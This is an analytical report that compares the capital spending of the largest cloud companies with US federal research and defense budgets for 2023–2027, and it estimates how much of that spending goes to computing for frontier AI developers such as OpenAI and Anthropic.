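The request cut total research by 18.5%, according to the center's figures. About nine tenths of that cut fell on civilian research. The plan was still severe for civilian science, but it cut military research much less than the Congressional Research Service's calculation suggests.

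The year the money belongs to is also debatable. Congress provided it in fiscal 2025, OMB counted it in 2026, and DoD has until September 2029 to use it. The department told Congress it planned to spend all of it in fiscal 2026, so the table includes it in that year. Moving it to 2025 would raise that year's research total to about $217 billion and lower the 2026 total to $190–195 billion. A sum over several years avoids the problem, as long as the money is counted only once.

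In one passage, the Congressional Research Service gives the reconciliation money for DoD development as $370.0 billion. This is a misprint, presumably for $37.0 billion, because $370.0 billion is more than twice the law's total for defense.

Money can also leave a research account after Congress has approved it. When funding lapsed in October 2025, the administration told DoD to pay troops with unused money from fiscal 2025. About $8 billion reportedly came from the development account, which is more than 5% of that year's total. It is unclear whether the department will return the money, and the table's 2025 figure does not reflect the transfer.

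### The Office of Science and its computing program

The Office of Science received $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026. Its largest program, Basic Energy Sciences, covers materials and chemistry and received $2.7 billion. High-energy physics received $1.2 billion, and nuclear physics, biology and fusion each received between $0.8 billion and $0.9 billion.

The computing program, Advanced Scientific Computing Research, received $1.12 billion, or 13% of the office's budget. It is the part of federal science that most resembles an AI data center business because it funds the laboratories' open supercomputers, but it also funds research in mathematics and computer science.

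The Congressional Research Service has published two figures for enacted DOE science funding in fiscal 2026. *Energy and Water Development* (2026) uses $8.25 billion, while an earlier report on research funding gives $8.4 billion because it includes $150 million left over from the 2021 infrastructure law. The 2027 request of $7.14 billion is 13% below the lower figure and 15% below the higher one.

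A third account of the same request, the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, shows no cut. It lists $8.38 billion for programs under the department's Under Secretary for Science, $116 million more than in 2026, but that total covers several offices besides the Office of Science. Most of the difference from the other two accounts almost certainly comes from a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, for which the administration requested $1.2 billion.

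The administration proposed to fund the new office with unspent money from the infrastructure law. The House Appropriations Committee's bill contained no money for it, and the committee's report did not mention it. The $8.38 billion therefore fairly describes what the administration wanted to spend on science, but most of the increase over the Office of Science's own request depended on a transfer that the committee left out.

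A reorganization at the Department of Energy could also make later figures harder to compare. The department announced in November 2025 that it was creating separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum research, which the Office of Science has traditionally funded. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether existing programs would move to the new offices. If they do, the Office of Science's budget could fall without any change in the amount of research.

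### What Congress did with the 2026 request

The President's fiscal 2026 request would have cut research funding by 55% at the National Science Foundation, 41% at the National Institutes of Health, 34% at NASA and 16% at the Department of Energy. Congress rejected almost all of these cuts.

Congress gave the National Institutes of Health $47.5 billion, compared with the President's request of $27.9 billion. The National Science Foundation received $8.8 billion, compared with a request of about $3.9 billion. Research and related programs at the Department of Energy received $21.0 billion, compared with a request of $17.8 billion, and the department's Office of Science received $1.3 billion more than requested. Congress also refused to merge the National Institutes of Health's 24 research institutes into eight.

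The budgets changed little from fiscal 2025. NASA's fell by 2% and the National Science Foundation's by 3%, while the National Institutes of Health's rose by 1%. The DoD development account grew by 3% to $148.6 billion, $5.4 billion more than the President requested.

Congress approved these budgets late. Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day government shutdown, the longest in history. The law funding the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation took effect on January 23, 2026, and Congress did not provide full-year funding for DoD and the National Institutes of Health until February 3, a third of the way through the fiscal year.

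An appropriation also does not determine how much research takes place. The Congressional Research Service warned that canceled grants, frozen funds and staff cuts could affect how agencies use their 2026 money. In fiscal 2025, with a stable budget, the National Institutes of Health began paying for many grants in full at the start instead of year by year. The average first payment rose from $598,000 to $969,000, so the number of new competitive grants fell from 10,086 in 2024 to 6,095 in 2025. For 2026, Congress barred the agency from using more of its money this way than it had in 2025.

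### The 2027 request and the drafts in Congress

The President sent Congress the fiscal 2027 request on April 3, 2026. Like the previous request, it combined deep cuts to civilian science with an increase for defense, but the defense increase was much larger. CSIS calls the $1.5 trillion defense request the largest since the Second World War.

Smith (2026) explains in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that the administration split the request in two. About $1.15 trillion would go through regular appropriations, including $1.072 trillion for DoD. The other $350 billion would need a new reconciliation law. By September no one had introduced that bill, and many people doubted it could pass.

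The $350 billion is a one-time addition, like the 2025 money, but more than twice as large. Without it, the 42% increase in defense shrinks to about 9%. That 9% is measured from a high base, because the fiscal 2026 total almost certainly includes the $156 billion from the earlier law. Compared with regular appropriations alone, which were roughly $900 billion in 2026, the $1.15 trillion would be an increase of more than a quarter. The House Appropriations Committee approved DoD's $1.072 trillion in June.

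The administration requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, close to the $7.09 billion request that Congress had rejected a few months earlier. It again proposed cutting biological and environmental research by more than half, to $396 million. It proposed cutting the computing program by only $12 million.

The House Appropriations Committee again disagreed with the President. Its bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, which the Congressional Research Service counts as a 3.3% increase. The increase is 1.5% if the 2026 budget includes leftover infrastructure money. The computing program would get $1.18 billion, about 5% more than in 2026. Biological and environmental research would lose $54 million, but the committee restored most of the President's proposed cut.

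The House committee's bill would cut NASA's science budget from $7.3 billion to $6 billion while giving human spaceflight much more money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published draft proposals for energy and science agencies on November 12 and for defense and health on November 16. In *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, McKenzie (2026) reports that the senators, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NASA as a whole $24.9 billion, compared with $24.4 billion now and the $18.8 billion the President requested.

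These drafts carry less weight than a bill that a committee has voted on. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is labeled a draft for the committee and its staff to use in preparing for the session where members can amend it. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, argued on its release that deterring America's adversaries is "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash". His remark suggests that even some Republicans are reluctant to depend on reconciliation for military budgets.

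None of the 2027 figures is law yet. Congress wanted to avoid another shutdown just before the midterm elections, so it passed a continuing resolution a month before the fiscal year began. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. The resolution funds agencies through December 11, 2026, mostly at fiscal 2026 levels, with some exceptions for DoD that the White House requested. While it is in effect, it also bars OMB from implementing a proposed rule that would change how agencies award research grants.

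Negotiations were still under way in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, warned that neither the amounts nor the protections for agencies were settled.

The final budget for civilian science will probably be close to the 2026 level. Congress rejected most of the same proposed cuts last year, and the House committee has already rejected the proposed cut to the Office of Science. If the negotiators miss the deadline, another continuing resolution would also keep spending near that level. Defense is harder to predict because much of the proposed increase depends on a second law. Until Congress passes that law, $1.15 trillion is a more realistic figure for the 2027 defense budget than $1.5 trillion.

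## Putting the two sides on the same basis

The five companies' capital spending was about three quarters of the federal research budget in 2023. It passed that budget in 2024 and will be about 3.6 times as large in 2026. The ratio falls to about two after excluding foreign assets, non-AI assets and the rise in component prices. Comparing the companies' research expense instead of their capital spending gives a ratio of about one, at least for 2024.

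Each figure in the table is capex for a calendar year divided by budget authority for the fiscal year of the same number.

| Capex divided by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First year capex was larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total federal research and development | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2024 |
| DOE Office of Science | 19* | 29 | 51 | 93 | Before 2020 |
| DoD development account | 1.1* | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | About 2021 |
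| Whole defense budget | 0.2* | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.73 | Not yet |

*An asterisk marks a ratio that uses a rounded 2023 budget: about $8.1 billion for the Office of Science, $140 billion for the DoD development account and $0.9 trillion for defense.*

The capex figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. They probably cover the same five companies, because the chart starts at $97 billion in 2020 and Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) gives the same total for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The missing federal research total for fiscal 2023, $198.9 billion, comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

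Capex was about 81% of the federal research budget in 2021 and 85% in 2022. The share fell to 77% in 2023 because the companies spent a little less and Congress provided more. In 2024, capex rose 56% and exceeded the research budget.

Capex still overtakes federal research in 2024 after adjusting for the federal fiscal year, which starts three months before the calendar year. A quarter of 2023's capex plus three quarters of 2024's gives about $219 billion for fiscal 2024, compared with $202 billion for research. The same method gives about $690 billion for fiscal 2026, which lowers the ratio of capex to research from 3.6 to 3.2. The mismatch matters more now than it did in 2024 because capex is growing by more dollars each year.

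Over the four years, capex totals about $1.6 trillion, about twice the $810 billion or so for federal research. "Four times the federal research budget" is therefore a fair description of 2026 but not of the whole period since 2023.

### The 2026 ratios in full

All of these ratios use Vanguard's $777 billion figure, which is partly a forecast. Using the five companies' own guidance instead, with leases included, would raise each ratio by about 7%.

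- Federal research: $777 billion ÷ $217.5 billion, the middle of the estimated range, is 3.6. Without the one-time military money the research budget is about $192.5 billion, and the ratio is 4.0.
- Office of Science: $777 billion ÷ $8.4 billion is about 93.
- DoD development account: $777 billion ÷ $148.6 billion is 5.2. Adding the $37.1 billion that OMB expected from the reconciliation law lowers it to 4.2.
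- Whole defense budget: $777 billion ÷ $1,060 billion is 0.73.

Capex of $777 billion a year is $2.13 billion a day. The Office of Science's budget for the year, which CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) also lists as $8.4 billion, equals a little under four days of capex. The office's $1.12 billion computing program equals about 13 hours of capex.

Those are averages for the year. In the third quarter, the five companies spent about $239 billion in 92 days, or $2.6 billion a day. At that rate, they spent the equivalent of the office's yearly budget in a little over three days.

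### Equipment against equipment

The federal spending most comparable to capex is R&D plant, the part of the research budget that covers facilities and equipment. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts it at $16.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $13.1 billion in fiscal 2025, with $16.8 billion requested for fiscal 2026. Capex was 14 times as large in 2024 and 32 times as large in 2025, and it is 46 times the request for 2026.

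The true ratio may be much higher, because agencies almost certainly relabeled existing spending as R&D plant. Reported R&D plant funding was only $5.9 billion in fiscal 2023, then nearly tripled in one year while total research funding hardly changed. Defense and natural resources account for the whole increase. In natural resources, R&D plant rose from about $0.2 billion to $2.7 billion although the total for that function fell slightly.

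The Congressional Research Service also seems to have used a smaller base. Its report on the fiscal 2025 request put the increase in facilities and equipment at $487 million, or 9%, which implies about $5.4 billion the year before. This year's capex is 130 to 145 times as large as a base of $5–6 billion.

Most of the equipment money also does not fund open science. Defense accounts for $10.3 billion of the 2026 request. General science, the budget function that includes the National Science Foundation and most of the Office of Science, accounts for $1.5 billion, which the largest cloud companies spend on capex in about 17 hours.

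Comparing only equipment on both sides therefore widens the gap by a factor of 13 or more. This is the right comparison for judging whether existing science budgets could buy a frontier-scale data center, but it is a poor guide to what the government could afford.

### Research against research

Capex leaves out most of what the companies pay their own researchers. *Tip of the Iceberg* (Aka, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gives a combined $227 billion of research and development expense in 2024 for Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. That is 14% more than the statistical center's $199.3 billion for all federal research in fiscal 2024.

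Aka's own comparison is less careful. The report compares the $227 billion with a "$172 billion U.S. federal R&D budget" in one place, and in another it says the companies outspent the government's non-defense research. The $227 billion is larger than either amount, but the $172 billion figure is below federal budget authority for research in every year from 2022 to 2025 and nearly twice the $94 billion that went to civilian research in 2024.

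Aka's group of companies also includes Apple and leaves out Oracle. Apple reported about $31 billion of research expense in its fiscal 2024 and Oracle about $9 billion, so replacing Apple with Oracle lowers the total to about $205 billion, roughly equal to the federal research budget.

Even that is probably too high. Amazon does not report research separately. Its "technology and infrastructure" line, which makes up more than a third of Aka's total, includes some of the cost of running its computers as well as its engineers' pay. In 2024 the five companies compared here probably spent somewhat less on research, by the federal definition, than the government did.

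Company research spending has grown since. Alphabet and Meta each reported close to $60 billion of research expense for 2025, up by about a quarter at Alphabet and nearly a third at Meta, while the federal total fell. *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta expects total expenses of up to $169 billion in 2026, partly because of the cost of recruiting AI staff. The five companies have probably passed the federal government in research spending by now, but by a modest margin compared with the gap in capex.

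Adding research expense to capex and comparing the sum with the federal budget would count some machines twice. When a company buys a server for its researchers, the price goes into capex at once and then into research expense gradually, as depreciation, over the server's working life.

### Foreign assets, warehouses and component prices

Some of the $777 billion pays for things outside the US or unrelated to AI, and some of it reflects dearer parts.

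The best available guide to where the money is spent is an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard, which expects the US to account for more than 80% of $800 billion of global AI and data center spending in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). The US share surely differs between companies. According to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, Meta spent its roughly $72 billion in 2025 primarily in the US, while Microsoft's $80 billion went to projects around the world.

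National accounts also suggest that a good deal of the money goes elsewhere. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that all American businesses together spent 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells in the third quarter, or about $800 billion a year in an economy of about $32 trillion. The five companies alone were spending at a rate of more than $950 billion a year. Unless the timing of leases explains the difference, the excess must have gone abroad or into things Klein's measure leaves out, such as warehouses and power equipment.

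Amazon accounts for most of the warehouse spending. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter capex outside its cloud business at about $28 billion. If non-cloud spending keeps the same share of Amazon's capex all year, excluding it removes roughly $77 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) gives a broader estimate, that about 75% of the five companies' 2026 capex would go to AI infrastructure. The forecast total was then about $600 billion, which left $150 billion for everything else. If all the growth in the forecast since then is for AI, the AI share is now about 80%, which would make 75% a cautious figure.

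Microsoft attributed 13% of its April guidance to higher component costs. Meta also named component prices as a reason for its higher spending, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for all five companies.

| Basis | Private side, $ billions | Federal side, $ billions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, no adjustment | 777 | 215–220 | 3.6 |
| US assets only (80%) | about 620 | 215–220 | 2.9 |
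| AI assets only (75%) | about 580 | 215–220 | 2.7 |
| Without higher component prices (−13%) | about 675 | 215–220 | 3.1 |
| Those three adjustments together | about 405 | 215–220 | 1.9 |
| Equipment against equipment | 777 | 5–17 | 46–145 |
| Research against research, 2024 | about 205 | 199–202 | about 1.0 |

The $405 billion estimate depends on the assumption that foreign assets, non-AI assets and price rises are spread evenly across the total, which nobody can check. It is probably low, because the two shares used to calculate it are both conservative. Even so, it is nearly twice the federal government's total research budget and 48 times the Office of Science's budget.

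Applying only the location and AI shares moves the year capex passed federal research from 2024 to 2025. Adjusted capex is about $145 billion for 2024, well below federal research, and about $250 billion for 2025, well above it.

Some uses of the comparison don't require all three adjustments. Foreign assets belong in a count of who has the computers, because a company still controls a data center it builds in Finland. Higher component prices belong in an estimate of what a government would pay, and should be removed only when the question is how many more machines the companies have. Non-AI assets, such as warehouses, should be excluded in every case.

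General inflation makes no difference to the yearly ratios, because deflating both sides of a ratio by the same index leaves it unchanged.

Only the research comparison changes the conclusion. The companies far outspend the government on machines, but in 2024 the government's total research effort was still about as large as theirs. Most federal research, however, is unrelated to AI.

### Who pays for American research

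Business has funded more US research and development than the federal government since around 1980. In 1964 the federal government paid for about 67% of it and business paid for about 31%. By 2022 business was paying for about three quarters, and the federal share was about 18%.

Federal research funding has grown in dollars, but business research has grown much faster. Federal funding was $14.2 billion in 1964, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, and about 14 times that in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the early figures are obligations that exclude R&D plant, and the recent ones use a narrower definition of development. Much of the recent growth in business research has come from the industries the cloud companies belong to. Aka attributes about 78% of the growth in research outside manufacturing to four industries,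 which include cloud providers, software publishers and internet companies.

Companies and the federal government also fund different kinds of work. Companies pay mainly for development, the stage closest to a product. The federal government put $44.9 billion into basic research in fiscal 2024, about half of it on health. Companies have less reason to fund research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves, so a larger private total does not make up for a cut at the National Institutes of Health. CSIS similarly notes that many of today's most important defense technologies grew out of research that civilian agencies supported.

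Since 2024, the purchases of five companies have exceeded the whole federal research budget, even without counting their research staff. In 1964, the government was the main customer for advanced computers and the main funder of research. A government program starting now would enter a field where private companies are already the largest buyers.

### Meta and national military budgets

In September 2026 Fortune reported that Meta plans to spend more this year than any country's military budget except those of the US, China and Russia. The article compared the top of Meta's guidance, $145 billion, with 2025 figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute: $954 billion for the US, an estimated $336 billion for China, an estimated $190 billion for Russia, $113 billion for Germany and $92 billion for India.

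The arithmetic is correct, even at the bottom of Meta's range, since $135 billion is still more than Germany spent. Both figures also cover a single year, which isn't true of many such comparisons.

But the years differ, and Meta's capex doubled between them. In 2025 Meta spent $72.2 billion, less than Germany or India spent on their militaries, so it would have ranked outside the top five. Military figures for 2026 do not exist yet, but Germany's military budget would have to grow by about a fifth to reach the bottom of Meta's range for that year.

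An army's budget also includes pay, fuel and pensions, while Meta's capex leaves out its payroll. The comparison gives a sense of the size of spending but doesn't measure power, partly because converting foreign budgets into dollars makes low-wage countries look weaker than they are, since a dollar buys more soldiers in India than in Germany.

### Capex and the US defense budget

The claim that capital spending will pass US defense spending by 2027 depends almost entirely on which defense figure is used. *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, from the investment firm Apollo, gives $917 billion for defense spending in 2025. Analysts expect capital spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

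| Defense figure | $ billions | 2027 capex divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 spending, from Apollo | 917 | 1.2 |
| Fiscal 2026 budget, with one-time money | about 1,060 | 1.04 |
| Fiscal 2027 request, regular appropriations only | about 1,150 | 0.96 |
| Fiscal 2027 request, whole | about 1,500 | 0.73 |

Capex will very likely exceed the 2025 or 2026 defense budget. Whether it will exceed the 2027 budget is too close to call, though it almost certainly will not if Congress approves the whole request. More than $400 billion of the request relies on mandatory money, which comes from outside the annual appropriations, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The rest, less than $1.1 trillion in regular appropriations, is about the same as the capex forecast.

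A cruder comparison sets several years of capex against one year of defense spending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, and Amazon Are About to Spend* (2026) quotes Tarek Robbiati, chief financial officer of the storage company Everpure, as saying that the largest cloud companies will spend about $3 trillion over three years, or "2 times the defense budget". Three years of defense spending at the 2026 level would total about $3.2 trillion, slightly more than the capex. At $1.5 trillion a year, the total would be $4.5 trillion, and capex would be two thirds of it.

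### Manhattan Projects per year

*AI Datacenter Investment Now Equals 5-7 Manhattan Projects Annually* (Smith), an article labeled as AI-generated, divides global data center capex of $250–300 billion a year by an inflation-adjusted Manhattan Project cost of $25–30 billion. That gives 8 to 12 projects a year, not the 5 to 7 in its title. The capex figure is also out of date, because the five companies alone now spend well over twice that amount.

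Correcting the division does not settle the matter, since people count Manhattan Projects in at least three ways:

1. One year of capex against the project's whole cost. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* puts that cost at roughly $36 billion in today's money. This year's $777 billion is about 22 times as much.
2. One year against one year. The project ran for about four years, so it cost about $9 billion a year on average, and capex is about 86 times as much.
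3. Share of the economy. The project's peak year took about 0.4% of GDP, and this year's capex is about 2.4%, or six times as much.

Smith's "5 to 7" is thus roughly right for 2026 by a method the article did not use.

Adjusting for inflation gives the cost of repeating the project at today's prices. A share of GDP gives the burden on the country in 1944, when the American economy was far smaller. The GDP share is the better measure of how large a national effort the AI buildout is, and it gives by far the smallest number of the three. It is also the fairer way to size a proposed state program, including one on the scale of Apollo.

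TechRadar's own comparison has a different fault. It compares the nearly $1.6 trillion invested in AI worldwide since 2013 with the cost of single American programs. Comparing totals with totals is sound, but the AI figure covers many competing investors around the world, so it is bound to be larger than the cost of any one project.

GDP shares can mislead too. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter quoted by Blockchain News, put Big Tech capex at about 1.9% of GDP in 2025, nearly as much as the largest projects of the 20th century combined. Those projects add up to about 2.2%: 0.6% each for Apollo, the interstate highways and the electricity expansion of 1949, plus 0.4% for the Manhattan Project. But they took place in different decades, so the country never paid for them all at once. The 1.9% also seems to cover more companies than the five here. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice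 as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capex at 1.4% of GDP that year.

Slok's comparison is more useful because it sets one private building boom against others. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies should reach 3.1% of GDP in 2027, more than twice the 1.2% peak of the telecom boom in 2000 and less than half the 6.6% peak of the housing boom in 2005. Both booms ended in a slump. The Manhattan Project's budget depended on Congress and the war rather than on investors' confidence.

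## Estimating how much private spending goes to frontier AI

Less than a fifth of the five companies' capital spending in 2026 buys computers for developing frontier AI. The rest pays for ordinary cloud services, inference, advertising systems and Amazon's warehouses. A state program could do without most of that, so total capital spending greatly overstates what the program would have to match.

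| Step | Share of the row above | 2026, $ billions | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | — | 777 | 777–840 |
| AI infrastructure | 75% | about 580 | 580–620 |
| Computing for frontier developers | 45% | about 260 | 190–320 |
| Research and training | 55% | about 140 | 95–220 |

The five companies do not report how much of their capex goes to frontier AI, so the last two rows rest on estimates of who uses the world's AI chips and for what. The figures in those rows could be wrong by a third or more.

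### From AI spending to frontier AI

The 75% in the second row is IEEE ComSoc's estimate for "AI infrastructure", which is a broad category. At Meta it includes the systems that choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. These large neural networks need thousands of GPUs to train and support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, including these systems, rather than to generative AI.

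Epoch AI estimates how much computing five developers use: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. It measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computers draw.

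The estimate for Google is much less certain. Its finance chief said that about half of Google's machine-learning computing served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half, mostly through business customers who use Gemini, and for 57% of the half Google keeps for itself. DeepMind's share of the whole is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%, or 46%, with a range of 32–67%. The estimate for Meta's lab is 52% of the company's AI computing, with a range of 33–81%.

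The next table gives the estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column prices them using Epoch AI's figure for Meta's long rental contracts, about $1.34 an hour per H100 equivalent, or about $11,700 a year.

| Developer | Computing at the end of 2025, millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range | Yearly cost at market rents, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
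| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 14 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 12 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 7 |
| Total | 6.1 | | 72 |

The five developers used 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and their share of the world total depends on how many AI chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the developers used 51%.

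Capex pays for new machines, so the developers' share of added computing matters more for this estimate than their share of existing computing. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to quadruple their computing in 2026 while the world total roughly triples. If the other three developers grow at the same rate as the world total, the five will take about 15 million of the 32 million H100 equivalents added this year, or 47%. The table at the start of the section uses 45%.

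That estimate is uncertain, partly because it assumes that the five cloud companies' machines divide among users in the same way as the world's. It leaves out frontier work inside Microsoft and Amazon, whose size Epoch AI does not know. It probably also leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25% to OpenAI's total.

### Research, training and inference

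Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research and training a larger share in 2024. Anthropic gave research a larger share than OpenAI did in 2025. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60–40 split.

Anthropic's share may have risen since. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and it reported $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion over the same months, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). That leaves at least $6.5 billion, or 73%,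 for everything else. Some of that must have gone to serving free users and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude heavily, so research and training made up at most about 73% of the total.

Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the computing cost of research and development for the half-year. This cannot be right, because it is more than Anthropic's entire computing expense. The figure is probably the company's whole research budget, including salaries.

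The training run that produces a finished model uses less than half of research computing. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to find out which designs, data and training methods work. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a minority of research computing at all three. By that measure, less than $70 billion of the $140 billion in the table's last row buys machines for final runs.

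A state program would start out behind. In theory, a latecomer should need fewer experiments because it can copy methods that others have already proved. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs, as that theory predicts, but Z.ai did not. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, so a government should not budget on the assumption that it can skip the experiments.

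*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Under this formula, a program with the same researchers as a leading lab but half the computing would progress 27% more slowly, and one with a tenth of the computing would progress at about a third of the lab's speed. The exponents are rough guesses. Tadepalli also argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them more computing, since they have more ideas to test. If so, the research share will not fall much even as the number of paying users grows.

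### What each developer pays

Outsiders can see something like a computing bill only for OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three labs belong to companies that own most of their computers and do not report how much computing the labs use.

| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.8 | 16.3 | about 50 |
| Anthropic | 2.5 | 6.8 | about 29–34* |

*An estimate: $8.9 billion for the first half, nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, and $10–15 billion assumed for the fourth.*

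OpenAI's 2026 figure comes from its president, Greg Brockman, who testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. It amounts to almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year.

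Anthropic's accounts also provide a check on the rental price used earlier. At that price, the company's computing at the end of 2025 should have cost about $14 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) puts the company's computing cost for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13 billion a year. The two annual figures are close enough to trust the method for labs that don't publish their computing costs.

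Market rent probably overstates what DeepMind's computing costs Google, which designs its own AI chips and pays no cloud company a profit margin. Epoch AI thinks Google's cost is under $1 an hour per H100 equivalent. At that rate, DeepMind's computing at the end of 2025 would have cost less than $14 billion a year. Alphabet also reports spending on "Alphabet-level activities", most of which is shared AI research. This was $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those figures include researchers' pay and some legal and charitable costs, but exclude inference for Google's products.

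The estimate for Meta's lab is roughly $12 billion a year, with a range of $7–19 billion. SpaceXAI's $7 billion figure is already out of date because SpaceX has since begun renting out computing capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use computing at its two Colossus data centers in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The payments come to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

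The five labs' computing will cost more than $110 billion in 2026, counting those Memphis machines only once. This is well under the $260 billion that the table at the start gives for frontier developers, but the two figures are compatible because capex counts the full price of a machine in the year a company buys it, while rent spreads the price over the years of use. When the stock of machines is tripling every year, spending on purchases far exceeds spending on rent.

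### Anthropic's future commitments

Anthropic's contracts show how fast spending on frontier AI will rise. An amended filing in November listed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The first public version, a week earlier, had indicated a total of up to $750 billion.

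Like Alphabet's trillion, this number covers too many years to set beside an annual budget. The dates make it usable:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, about 75% more than Anthropic's current rate of spending on computing.
- $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Taking off the first year leaves about $378 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year.
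- Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

About $214 billion of the total is not firm because it depends on contracts with termination rights or conditions that must be met before they start. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed price.

Anthropic looks able to afford the $69.8 billion due in the coming year, but paying the sums due in 2028 and later depends on revenue it does not have yet. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its planned share sale, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to limit its growth. However, most of its customers can leave at short notice, as Kahn points out, while many of its own contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use.

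### The cost of one leading site

Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, is among the largest AI data centers in use. On Oracle's September earnings call, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. The call, available in Chinese in 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, also included the details needed to estimate the site's cost. Oracle has handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, or 75% of the planned total. It delivered 131,000 GPUs to the site between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter.

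Oracle gave no total for the number of chips, but there are two ways to get one from the power:

1. Across all its sites that quarter, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts and just over 300,000 GPUs, or about 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU. At that rate, 618 megawatts supports about 220,000.
2. Epoch AI puts the GB200, a recent Nvidia chip, at about 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the server and network. At that rate, 618 megawatts supports about 295,000.

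The last two quarters' deliveries alone come to about 200,000, so either answer is possible. If the chips are GB200s, the six buildings hold 560,000 to 750,000 H100 equivalents, which is between a third and just over two fifths of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Industry surveys from August 2025 put three-year rentals at $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $3.96 for its successor, the GB300. At those rates, the six buildings would rent for $6–10 billion a year. Prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, which brings the range to $8–13 billion. A fair working figure is $10 billion a year.

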